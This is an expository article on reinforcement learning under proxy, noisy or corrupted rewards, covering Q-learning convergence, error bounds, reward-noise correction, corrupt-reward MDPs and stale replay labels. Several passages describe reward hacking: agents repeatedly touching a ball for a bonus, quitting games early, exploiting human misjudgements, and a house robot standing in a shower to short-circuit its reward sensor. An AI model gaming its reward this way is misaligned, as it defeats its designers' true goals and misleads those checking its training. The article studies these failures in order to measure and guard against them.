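# Stability of reinforcement learning when the reward signal is a proxy or partly unobservable

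## Learning from rewards, and the ways a reward signal can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game, a warehouse or a conversation with a user. At each time step t, the agent observes the environment's state sₜ and takes an action aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, and the agent receives a number rₜ, the reward. The agent's policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so the reward is its only feedback on how well it is behaving.

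Someone has to decide how the reward is calculated, which is often difficult. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car in city traffic, where no simple formula defines success. The true reward expresses what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it, and the proxy reward is what the agent trains on instead.

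The agent's aim is a high total over time, not a high reward at the next step. That total is the return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. This gives the agent a slight incentive to reach rewards sooner. A discount factor below 1 also keeps the return finite. If no reward is larger than 1, the return cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

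### The Markov decision process

The standard model of this situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a) for the expected reward, and the discount factor. Its central assumption is the Markov property:

P(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

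The next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. A chess diagram does not quite have this property, because a player may castle only if the king and rook have never moved, and the diagram does not show whether they have. The property holds if the description of the position also includes castling rights and a few similar facts.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) applies the same repair to games in which a single screen image does not reveal the full situation. It defines the state as the whole sequence of images and actions, which makes the game a Markov decision process. The network itself received only the last four frames, as an approximation of that sequence.

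### Q-learning

The Q-function of a policy gives, for each state and action, the expected return from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. Write Q* for the Q-function of the best possible policy. It satisfies Bellman's equation:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action in whatever state comes next. An agent that knows Q* has solved its problem, because it only has to pick the action with the highest value. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates Q* from experience. After each transition (s, a, r, s′) the agent changes one entry in its table of estimates:

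Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is its current estimate of the best it can do from the new state. The target is r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). The bracket is the gap between the target and the old estimate, and the learning rate η sets how much of that gap the update closes.

Murphy gives the example of a corridor of three squares with an exit at each end. Leaving by the bottom exit, next to square 3, gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. With γ = 0.9, η = 1 and every estimate starting at 0, the first episode changes only the estimate for the final step, so going down from square 3 gets the value 1. In the second episode, the step from square 2 into square 3 has the target 0 + 0.9 × 1, so going down from square 2 gets the value 0.9. In the third episode, going down from square 1 gets the value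 0.81. The effect of the reward spreads back one square per episode.

It travels because the target for square 2 contains the estimate for square 3. Updating one value estimate towards a target that contains another is called bootstrapping. An agent could instead wait for the end of the episode and use the return it collected (the Monte Carlo method), but this is usually slower and noisier. With bootstrapping, a wrong reward at one place alters the estimates at every place from which the agent can reach it.

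Q-learning is also off-policy, meaning that the agent can learn about one policy from data that another policy collected. The maximum in the target is the estimated value of the best-looking next action, even though the agent often takes a different action to explore. The Atari agent of Mnih and colleagues acted at random at the start of training, and still took a random action one time in ten after the first million frames. Because the update does not depend on which policy chose the action, the data can also come from an older version of the agent or from another system's logs.

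A table with an entry for every state and action is out of the question when the state is a screen of 210 × 160 pixels. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula, nowadays mostly a neural network Q(s, a; w) with adjustable weights w, and the update shifts the weights:

w ← w + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; w) − Q(s, a; w) ] ∇Q(s, a; w)

The gradient ∇Q is the direction to move the weights to raise the estimate for s and a. Neighbouring states share those weights, so the network can give a sensible value to a screen it was never trained on. But the shared weights also mean that a correction at one state changes the estimates at others, possibly including the state s′ used to compute the target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) studies how combining function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning can make the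 estimates diverge. The section on target networks discusses this danger.

### Policy gradients

Another family of methods adjusts the policy directly. Let θ be the weights of a network that outputs action probabilities. The agent plays an episode and then applies the REINFORCE rule:

θ ← θ + η Σₜ γᵗ (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

Each action becomes more probable if the return that followed it was above a baseline b(sₜ), and less probable if it was below. The baseline is typically an estimate of the average return from that state, and it reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update. For many common kinds of policy, these methods provably converge to a local optimum, as Murphy notes, though the gradient estimates can be very noisy. Many practical versions add a learned value function and use it to bootstrap returns. Developers of language models mostly use methods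 from this family, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next word-piece. The reward usually comes from a reward model, a learned function that predicts human judgements, or from a verifier, a program or model that marks the answer right or wrong.

### Three devices from the deep Q-network

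Q-learning with a neural network had a reputation for being unstable until researchers at DeepMind built the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from screen images. Three techniques from that line of work, developed between 2013 and 2016, come up repeatedly below.

A replay memory stores past transitions, and each update draws a random batch from it instead of using only the latest step. Lin proposed the idea in 1992, and the first DQN, by Mnih and colleagues, stored the one million most recent frames.

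A target network is a delayed copy of the value network, used only to compute the estimates in the training targets. The 2015 version of DQN introduced it and updated the copy only at fixed intervals.

The maximum of noisy value estimates tends to be too high. To reduce this bias, a double estimator uses one set of estimates to pick the next action and another to value it. Van Hasselt proposed it for tabular Q-learning in 2010. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) adapted it to DQN by using the target network to value the chosen action.

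In the Atari games, the emulator computes the score exactly and reports every change in it, which is about as clean as a reward signal gets. DQN was nevertheless trained on a mild proxy for the score. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so that one learning rate would suit all the games, and then tested the agent on the unmodified games. They acknowledged that the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one. During training, a target worth 200 points earned the same reward as a target worth 10.

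### Five kinds of defect

Most rewards are in worse shape than an Atari score. Write r for the true reward and r̂ for the number the agent receives.

An error in the reward signal is random if, given the true reward r, the observed reward r̂ does not depend on the state s or the agent's action a: P(r̂ | r, s, a) = P(r̂ | r). For example, a clerk who mistypes one exam mark in fifty, regardless of who sat the exam, makes random errors. Random errors can still be more common for some true rewards than for others. A verifier that rejects one in ten correct answers and never passes a wrong one makes only random errors, provided that every correct answer is equally likely to be rejected.

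A reward error is systematic when it depends on features of the state or output, as when a verifier rejects correct answers mainly when they are short. The agent can learn to trigger or avoid such an error. A teacher who gives higher marks to longer essays makes the same kind of error. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it, let go and touch it again, forever. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards, and warn that an agent trained on human approval may exploit mistakes in human judgement. Such behaviour is usually called reward hacking.

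Some systematic differences between a proxy and the true reward are harmless. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that a designer can safely add a bonus of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state. Suppose Φ is 1 when the agent is touching the ball and 0 when it is not. Making contact then earns γ, and losing it on the next step subtracts 1, which discounting reduces to γ. The cycle nets zero, so the agent gains nothing by repeating it. A proxy is dangerous when its errors change the ranking of policies, and it can look quite unlike the true reward without doing that.

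Rewards can also be missing. A delivery driver's customers may rate only some trips, even though the driver does the same work on the others. This differs from sparse reward, where the agent sees a reward at every step but it is almost always zero. It is easy to confuse the two in code by recording "no rating" as 0, which replaces a missing reward with a false one. The resulting error is systematic if some kinds of trip get fewer ratings. A section below covers the monitor, the process that determines whether the agent sees a reward.

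The reward can change during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, this is by design, because people keep refining the objective while the agent learns. It can cause problems with a replay memory, which may still hold rewards from an older reward model until someone relabels them.

Finally, the reward may depend on history. With a café's loyalty card, the tenth coffee is free because of the nine bought before it. Adding the number of stamps to the state restores the Markov property, but often nobody knows which facts to add. Murphy gives the example of an agent in the video game Minecraft that has to shear a sheep to obtain wool. One frame, or even a pair of frames, may not show whether it has succeeded. That system used a reward model that scores how well a sequence of recent frames matches the written goal.

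These defects often occur together. A run that trains on human feedback may have noisy labels, a reward model with exploitable flaws, judgements on only a fraction of the agent's behaviour, and a reward model that changes every few thousand steps. Distinguishing these defects is still useful because a remedy for one can do nothing for another. For example, averaging many labels from the same teacher reduces her random errors but doesn't correct her bias towards long essays.

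### Three questions to keep apart

If a faulty sensor in the corridor example reports a reward of 2 for leaving by the top exit, where the true reward is 0, Q-learning still converges. The values of going up become 2, 1.8 and 1.62 from squares 1, 2 and 3, while the value of going down from square 3 is still only 1, so the learned policy goes up from every square. Its true return is 0, whereas going down would have given 0.81, 0.9 and 1 from squares 1, 2 and 3.

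Learning settles, and a plot of the value estimates would be flat. The estimates are correct for the reward the sensor gave, but the resulting behavior is as bad by the true reward as this corridor allows. Someone who looked only at the training curves would call the run a success.

Value estimates can be wrong without making the policy worse. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that if every estimate were too high by the same amount, the ranking of actions would not change. In their Double DQN experiments, they tested whether overestimation does harm in practice. They compared the value estimates during training with the discounted return that the finished agent collected, and recorded the game score separately. DQN's estimates ended well above the returns in the six games they plotted, and in the two games with the most extreme overestimation, the score fell when the overestimation began.

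That last check was possible because an Atari game displays its score. The designer of a household robot or a chatbot can use the training logs to check whether the estimates settled and whether they match the proxy returns. But to judge the behaviour by the true reward, she needs evidence from outside the training signal, such as a careful human inspection of what the agent did.

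## What a convergence proof promises when the reward is a proxy

In the corridor example, a faulty sensor led Q-learning to the wrong exit, but the value estimates settled as smoothly as they would have with a working sensor. Watkins outlined a proof in 1989 that Q-learning with a table of estimates converges, and he and Dayan gave a fuller version in 1992. The proof does not assume that the reward is the one the designer wanted, so the result also applies with the faulty sensor.

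### What the theorem assumes

The convergence theorem for Q-learning covers a finite Markov decision process in which the agent stores one estimate for each state-action pair. Under five conditions, the estimates converge with probability 1 to Q*, the Q-function of the best policy. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) proves this almost from first principles, and *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) contains a machine-checked proof, so the theorem itself is not in doubt.

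The agent has to try every action in every state infinitely often. Taking a random action a fixed fraction of the time achieves this only if the agent can always return to the states it has left. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) describes how this can fail. If episodes restart only at terminal states, an agent that enters a closed group of non-terminal states, such as a pit a robot can't climb out of, will stay there forever and visit every state outside the group only finitely often. Exploration may fade as training goes on, but *Robbins-Monro conditions for persistent exploration learning strategies* (2018) requires it to fade slowly enough to suit the learning rate.

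The learning rate has to shrink, neither too fast nor too slowly. Write ηₙ for the rate at the nth update of a given state and action. The Robbins–Monro conditions are:

Σ ηₙ = ∞ and Σ ηₙ² < ∞

The rate ηₙ = 1/n satisfies both conditions and makes the estimate a plain average of its targets. With ηₙ = 1/n², the rates add up to only 1.64, so the estimate may stop short of the right value. A constant rate violates the second condition, so random targets keep the estimate moving. For example, if an action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and nothing follows it, an estimate with η = 0.1 fluctuates around 0.5 forever, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. η = 1 worked in Murphy's corridor only because nothing there was random.

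The convergence proof requires the reward to be bounded. *Convergence of Q-value in case of Gaussian rewards* (2020) replaces this condition with the weaker one that the reward has a finite second moment, which allows normally distributed noise.

The last two conditions are stationarity, meaning that the reward function and transition probabilities don't change, and the Markov property. Both are easy to overlook because they are part of the definition of a Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, lists only the visits, the bounded reward and the learning rates as assumptions of the theorem. Retraining a reward model mid-run breaks stationarity. A reward that depends on earlier actions the state doesn't record, as with a loyalty card, breaks the Markov property. Later sections cover both problems.

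### Why a proxy doesn't disturb convergence

Suppose the agent receives a proxy reward with expected value R̂(s, a), and that this proxy is fixed and Markov. Imagine updating every entry of the table at once, using exact averages instead of samples. Call this operation T:

(TQ)(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Now apply T to two different tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and subtract:

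(TQ₁)(s, a) − (TQ₂)(s, a) = γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ maxₐ′ Q₁(s′, a′) − maxₐ′ Q₂(s′, a′) ]

The reward was the same in both, so it has cancelled. The two maxima in the bracket cannot differ by more than the largest difference between the tables, which we can write ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖. Averaging over next states cannot increase it either. Therefore:

‖TQ₁ − TQ₂‖ ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

Each update shrinks the largest disagreement to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.9, a disagreement of 10 falls to 9 or less after one update and below 1 after 22. Any two starting tables therefore converge to Q̂*, the only fixed point of T. The argument does not depend on the values of R̂, so a wrong reward moves the fixed point but does not change the rate of shrinking.

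Real Q-learning updates one entry at a time from a single random transition. The shrinking learning rate averages out the randomness, and T moves the estimates towards the fixed point.

Regehr and Ayoub prove convergence by building an artificial decision process from the agent's own records. To simulate taking action a in state s, the process looks up the most recent time the agent did that and uses the recorded outcome with probability equal to the learning rate at that time. Otherwise it goes back to the previous time and applies the same rule, and so on. The agent's current table is the optimal Q-function of this artificial process. As the records accumulate, the process's rewards and transition probabilities converge to those the agent has been experiencing. In effect, Q-learning solves a reconstruction of its environment, and if the agent's sensor is faulty, the sensor's readings are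 correct in that reconstruction.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the convergence of Q-learning to show that the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, becomes optimal in the limit. When the reward is a proxy, the policy becomes optimal for that proxy.

### How much true value the proxy can cost

Suppose the proxy never differs from the true reward by more than ε in any state and for any action. Write V^π for the expected true return of a policy π from some starting state, and V̂^π for its expected proxy return. The two returns differ by at most ε at the first step, γε at the second, γ²ε at the third and so on. Adding these up gives:

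|V̂^π − V^π| ≤ ε / (1 − γ)

This is the reward part of the simulation lemma, which also covers errors in the transition probabilities. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the usual version greatly overstates the damage from wrong transition probabilities. If only the reward is wrong, the paper's improved bound reduces to the same ε/(1 − γ), and the paper gives an example where the error reaches that bound.

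The agent, however, does not keep its policy fixed. It looks for the policy π̂ with the highest proxy return, and we want to compare that with the policy π* that has the highest true return. Lobel and Parr split the loss into three parts:

V^π* − V^π̂ = (V^π* − V̂^π*) + (V̂^π* − V̂^π̂) + (V̂^π̂ − V^π̂)

The first bracket is how much the proxy undervalues the best policy, which is at most ε/(1 − γ). The middle bracket is zero or negative because π̂ maximizes the proxy return. The last bracket is how much the proxy overvalues the learned policy, which is also at most ε/(1 − γ). So the loss in true value is at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

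Take an environment with one state, two actions and γ = 0.9. The action "work" has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1. The action "loop" has a true reward of 0, but the proxy pays 1.5 for it. The fixed point is:

Q̂*(loop) = 1.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 15

Q̂*(work) = 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5

If the agent starts from zero and repeats "loop" with η = 1, its estimate rises smoothly through 1.5, 2.85 and 4.065 towards 15. The agent then loops forever. Its estimate of 15 matches the proxy return it collects, so the check van Hasselt and colleagues used would detect no overestimation. Its true return is 0, while "work" would have earned 10.

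The bound for this example is 2 × 1.5/0.1 = 30, which is correct but useless, because no policy can lose more than 10 when true rewards lie between 0 and 1. In general, the bound is informative only if ε is less than half the range of the true reward. This threshold doesn't depend on the discount factor γ, because the bound and the largest possible loss are both proportional to 1/(1 − γ).

The factor of 2 is needed, though. Suppose the proxy gives 0.49 for "work" and 0.51 for "loop", with the true rewards still 1 and 0. Then ε is 0.51 and the bound is 10.2. The agent again chooses "loop" and loses 10. The worst case is a proxy that both undervalues the good behaviour and overvalues the bad behaviour.

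In practice, nobody can test every state and action to find the maximum error ε, but a designer can measure the average error on a sample of behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen distribution of transitions, and shows that the loss is at most proportional to that distance. But the bound also contains a factor K, which must be at least as large as the highest ratio between how often an optimal policy for either reward makes a transition and how often that transition occurs in the chosen distribution. If the trained agent makes some transition 1,000 times as often as it occurs in the test sample, K is at least 1,000. An agent that has found a loop that the proxy over-rewards will repeat it far more often than it occurs in any sample taken before training.

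### Shifts and rescalings

A large ε can also be harmless. Suppose the proxy is r̂ = a·r + b, where a is positive. In a task that never ends, every policy's proxy return is:

V̂^π = a·V^π + b / (1 − γ)

Adding 1,000 to every reward makes ε 1,000, but it adds the same term to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies doesn't change and the agent loses nothing.

Adding a constant b to every reward can change the optimal policy when the agent's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts. An episode of T steps collects a total discounted bonus of b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which depends on T. For example, suppose an agent chooses at each step between finishing a task, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and idling, which gives 0. With γ = 0.9, it should finish at once. Adding 0.2 to every reward makes finishing worth 1.2 and idling forever worth 0.2/0.1 = 2, so the agent never finishes.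 A negative shift can make an agent end an episode that it should prolong.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is safe even when episode length varies, because it multiplies every return by that number. The designer can correct for the shift by subtracting b or by giving the agent b at every step after the episode has ended. In the example, finishing would then be worth 1.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3, which beats idling by 1, as it should.

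### Random errors and the corrected reward

Random errors turn out to be closely related to shifts and rescalings. Suppose the true reward is 0 or 1. Let e₊ be the probability that a true 1 shows up as 0, and e₋ the probability that a true 0 shows up as 1. Because the errors are random, these rates are the same in every state and for every action. Define the error index:

J = 1 − e₊ − e₋

The average observed reward is 1 − e₊ when the true reward is 1 and e₋ when it is 0. This equals e₋ + J·r, where r is the true reward and J = 1 − e₊ − e₋. As long as J is positive, an agent in a continuing task will learn the right policy from the uncorrected rewards, though it will need more data. If J is 0, the observed reward carries no information. If J is negative, the agent learns to prefer the worst policy.

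When episode length varies, the added e₋ can change which policy is best, as any constant shift in the reward can. In the finish-or-idle task with e₊ = 0.1 and e₋ = 0.3, finishing gives an average reward of 0.9, while idling forever has a value of 0.3/0.1 = 3.

Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, correct the reward before the agent learns from it. If the error rates are known, the correction for rewards of 0 and 1 is:

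observed 1 → (1 − e₋) / J

observed 0 → −e₋ / J

With error rates of 0.1 and 0.3, J is 0.6. An observed 1 becomes 0.7/0.6 = 1.167 and an observed 0 becomes −0.3/0.6 = −0.5. When the true reward is 1, the agent receives 1.167 nine times in ten and −0.5 otherwise, which averages to 1. When the true reward is 0, it receives 1.167 three times in ten and −0.5 otherwise, which averages to 0. So idling is again worth 0 and finishing 1.

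The method extends to any number of reward levels. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry in row j and column k is the probability of observing level k when the true level is j. If C is invertible and R is the vector of true levels, the corrected levels are C⁻¹R.

The correction matters more with three or more reward levels, because random errors can then reverse the ranking of actions even in a continuing task. Suppose a sensor reads rewards of 0 and 1 correctly but reports a reward of 2 as 0 in 60% of cases. An action with a reward of 2 then has an average observed reward of 0.8, so an uncorrected agent prefers the action with a reward of 1. The correction replaces each observed 2 with 5, which brings the average back to 2.

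Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with corrected rewards converges to the optimal Q-function for the true reward. Their proof adds only one step to the standard proof. The corrected reward equals the true reward on average, so the expected update is the same as with the true reward. The extra noise has finite variance, and the shrinking learning rate averages it out.

Wang and colleagues show that noise in the reward multiplies the number of samples needed by at most the order of 1/det(C)², where C is the confusion matrix. For rewards of 0 and 1, the determinant is J, so the factor in the example is 1/0.6², or about 2.8. If both error rates are 0.4, it is 25, and if both are 0.45, it is 100. The bound applies to a simplified version of Q-learning that can sample any state and action on demand. An agent that has to explore to reach states may need more samples.

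Their experiments include the game CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns +1 for every step until the pole falls or 200 steps have passed. The score is the episode length, so shifts in the reward matter. Wang and colleagues replaced some of the rewards with −1. With 10% replaced, the average reward per step is still 0.8, so the agent should keep the pole up. With 70% replaced, the average is −0.4, so the agent does best to let it fall quickly. Consistent with this, DQN without correction averaged 187.2 steps at 10% noise and 17.2 at 70%. At 70% noise, correction with known error rates raised DQN's average to 185.8 and tabular Q-learning's from 56.6 to 177.6.

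Agents that only averaged the uncorrected rewards generally failed to reach the best policy, because averaging reduces the variance of the reward estimate but doesn't remove its bias.

### When nobody knows the error rates

The error rates usually have to be estimated. Wang and colleagues do this by collecting repeated rewards for the same state and action, taking the most common one as the true reward, and counting how often the others occur. This works only if the true reward for each state and action is always the same. Suppose the observed reward for an action is 1 on 70% of tries. The true reward could be 1 every time, with e₊ = 0.3, or it could be 1 on only 70% of tries, with no errors, and the observations would be identical. The method also requires the true reward to be observed more often than any wrong one.

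The binary formula shows what happens if the estimates are off. Suppose the designer assumes rates that give an index J′ and a false-positive rate e₋′. The corrected reward then averages:

(J / J′)·r + (e₋ − e₋′) / J′

This is again a rescaling and a shift. The mistake doesn't matter in a continuing task as long as J and J′ have the same sign, but it can matter a lot in the finish-or-idle task. If the designer believes that e₋ is 0.2 when it is really 0.3, finishing averages 1.0 and each idle step averages 0.143. Idling forever is then worth 1.43, more than finishing, so the agent idles despite the correction.

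In Atari games, where the state is an image and hardly ever repeats, Wang and colleagues treated adjacent frames as one state to collect repeated rewards. They report that estimated corrections raised a PPO agent's scores by an average of 84.6% over five games at a noise level of 0.1, and by 80.8% at 0.3. The results varied widely between games. At 0.3, the score with the correction rose from 920 to 4,094 in Carnival but fell from 409 to 262 in Seaquest. Some of this may be luck, since there were only about three training runs per game. The same question arises on a larger scale in the experiments on language models with faulty verifiers, discussed in the section on telling an unstable run from a stable run on the wrong reward.

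Correcting the reward with a single estimated error rate cannot fix an error that depends on what the agent did. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct long answer, rejects 20% of correct short ones and never passes a wrong one. If half of the correct answers are short, the overall e₊ is 0.1, and the corrected reward for an accepted answer is 1/0.9 = 1.11. Correct long answers then earn 1.11 on average, and correct short ones earn 0.89. The reward for a correct short answer is still 80% of the reward for a correct long one, so the agent has as much reason as before to write long answers.

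### Systematic errors and the corrupt reward model

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) modeled errors of this sort with a corrupt reward Markov decision process, which adds a corruption function to an ordinary Markov decision process. In each state s, this function turns the true reward R(s) into the observed reward R̂(s), and it can differ from state to state. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum observed reward of 1. The corruption function turns any true reward into 1 in the shower but may leave the reward unchanged elsewhere.

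To the agent, this looks like a normal decision process with reward R̂, so all of the convergence theory applies, and a tabular Q-learning agent ends up in the shower. Everitt and colleagues asked whether a cleverer agent could do better. They measured performance by regret, which is how much less total true reward the agent gets than an agent that knows the environment.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a "no free lunch" theorem: if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the greatest worst-case regret of any policy.

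The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in the mirror image every true reward R(s) becomes 1 − R(s), while the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two environments sum to 1 at each step. In the mirror image of the two-action example, "loop" has a true reward of 1 and "work" has a true reward of 0. If the agent works on k of 100 steps, its regret is 100 − k in the original environment and k in the mirror image, so its regret is at least 50 in one of them.

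The theorem shows that an agent cannot establish that its observed rewards are trustworthy from those rewards alone, however many it collects. The designer has to add some knowledge of how they relate to the true reward. The theorem doesn't rule out useful proxies, since in real applications nobody thinks that every corruption is equally plausible.

Everitt and colleagues assume that corruption is rare. Some states are known to be safe, such as those where the robot is back in the lab, and at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They also make the environment easy by assuming that the agent can reach every state, can stay in any state it likes, and has many states with high true reward to choose from. They consider it unrealistic to assume that the observed and true rewards never differ by more than some ε, as in the 2ε/(1 − γ) bound, because in all of their examples the corrupt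 states have high observed rewards and little or no true reward.

They proved that even this is not enough, because an agent that maximises observed reward can still have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The same holds for an agent that knows about the corruption, treats the observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward. After exploring, this agent will nearly always rate one state above the rest. There is another possible environment with the same observed rewards in which that state is corrupt and truly the worst, while the state that looked worst is truly the best. This takes only two corrupt states, so knowing that corruption is rare does not help an agent that cannot find out which states are corrupt.

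### Getting information from somewhere else

Everitt and colleagues argue that the difficulty arises because the agent can learn a state's reward only by being in that state. If standing in the shower inflates the reward the robot observes, nothing it observes elsewhere can reveal the error. They therefore consider "decoupled" feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone whether standing in the shower is a good idea.

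If at most q states give corrupt reward observations, an agent can provably learn the true reward function in finite expected time, provided it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, most of the observations are correct, so a majority vote gives the true reward. For example, if q is 1, three states are enough because at least two of them give the correct reward.

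This assumes that the corruption depends on the state the agent is in when it gets the information, not on the state the information is about. The assumption fits a broken sensor but not a supervisor who misjudges a certain kind of behaviour wherever she hears about it, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such misjudgements need different assumptions. The value of an additional source therefore depends on whether it goes wrong in the same places as the reward.

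Where no additional source is available, the paper suggests optimising less hard. A quantilising agent picks at random among states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of going to the one with the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the environment is easy in the sense above, the agent's average regret is at most about 0.06 per step. The bound rises to 0.19 if up to 1% are corrupt. The method needs high-reward states to be far more numerous than corrupt ones, and it gives up some reward even when no states are corrupt. Ordinary exploration noise does not offer the same protection, since a random action may well lead back to the corrupt state.

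*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) combines a proxy reward with a different kind of human feedback. A person watches short segments of the agent's behaviour and may pick a state and name a better action. The algorithm, ICoPro, first adjusts the Q-function until the suggested actions mostly have the highest values. It then trains on the proxy reward, adding a penalty whenever the value of a suggested action does not exceed the alternatives by a set margin. In the two-action example, a person would replace "loop" with "work". The proxy would keep pushing the value of "loop" up, while the penalty would push it down relative to "work". Which effect was stronger would depend on their weights and on how much the proxy over-rewarded "loop".

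Combining the proxy with corrections mostly did better than using either alone. Jiang and colleagues collected corrections on at most 1% of the agent's steps. In the Atari game Boxing, an agent trained only on the proxy scored 2.0 and one trained only on corrections scored 25.0, while ICoPro, which uses both, scored 61.5. In Alien, however, imitating the corrections alone did as well as ICoPro. The Atari results are weaker evidence about faulty proxies than they seem. The proxy was the sign of each score change, and the simulated labeller was an agent trained on that same proxy, so its corrections could speed up learning but would share the proxy's flaws.

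In a small driving-simulation test, the proxy reward only penalised crashes, and real people supplied 500 corrections. The ICoPro agent crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for an agent that only imitated the corrections, and it drove slightly faster. Jiang and colleagues expect the proxy and the corrections to help each other because they probably fail in different situations, but they have no theorem stating which assumptions about them would guarantee this.

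## Replay memory and reward labels that have gone out of date

Q-learning converges even when the reward is wrong, as long as the reward stays the same. But designers often improve the reward during training, and an agent that learns from stored experience then keeps learning from the old rewards.

### Store, sample, update

In replay, the agent stores each transition (s, a, r, s′) in its memory and discards the oldest one when the memory is full. Every few steps, it samples a random batch of stored transitions and applies the Q-learning update to each one, using its current value estimates. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual DQN settings of a memory of one million transitions and a batch of 32 for every four new steps. The agent therefore uses each transition 32/4 = 8 times on average before discarding it. This average doesn't depend on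 the size of the memory, but with a smaller memory the eight uses happen over a shorter time.

Replay mixes old and new experience, which makes the training batches less correlated. Without it, a robot that spends an hour in one corridor trains only on that corridor during that time, and its estimates for other rooms can drift because the network shares its weights between states. Replay also lets the network train on the same transition several times, which matters most for rare ones, such as a single lucky success.

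The drawback is that each batch reflects a mixture of past policies. In a full memory of one million transitions, the average transition is 500,000 steps old, so the network has had about 125,000 updates since the agent collected it. Q-learning can still use such data because it is off-policy. With a table of estimates, the old policies only affect how often each entry is updated. A network can't fit every entry exactly, so it best fits the situations that the old policies visited most. The mixture can also contribute to divergence (covered in the next section), and it affects what an agent learns from ambiguous observations (covered in a later section).

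### When a reward model writes the labels

In an Atari game, the stored reward r is a fact about the game, but when a reward model supplies r, it is a prediction by the version of the model in use at the time. Once the designer retrains the model, every reward already in the memory is a stale label, meaning one from a version no longer in use.

Take a memory of 100,000 transitions, with one added per step, and a reward model that the designer replaces every 20,000 steps. Just before the next replacement, the current model has labelled only the latest 20,000 transitions, so 80% of the labels are stale. Suppose that the old models all scored some action 1, the current model scores it 0, and the agent has taken it at a steady rate. The average label for that action is:

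0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

If every model scores a rival action 0.5, the agent prefers the action that the current model rates as worthless. If it took that action at every step with γ = 0.9, its value estimate would be too high by 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. Learning can settle on this wrong value because the average label changes slowly.

The share of stale labels depends on the size of the memory relative to the replacement interval:

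| Memory size | Stale just before a replacement | Stale on average | Steps until half the labels are current |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0% | 25% | 5,000 |
| 20,000 | 0% | 50% | 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 60% | 80% | never |
| 100,000 | 80% | 90% | never |

Immediately after a replacement, all the labels are stale whatever the memory size.

Overestimates of an action's value partly correct themselves, since the agent keeps choosing the action and collecting new labels for it. Underestimates take longer to correct. If the old models scored an action 0 and the current model scores it 1, its average label is 0.2, and the agent tries it only when exploring.

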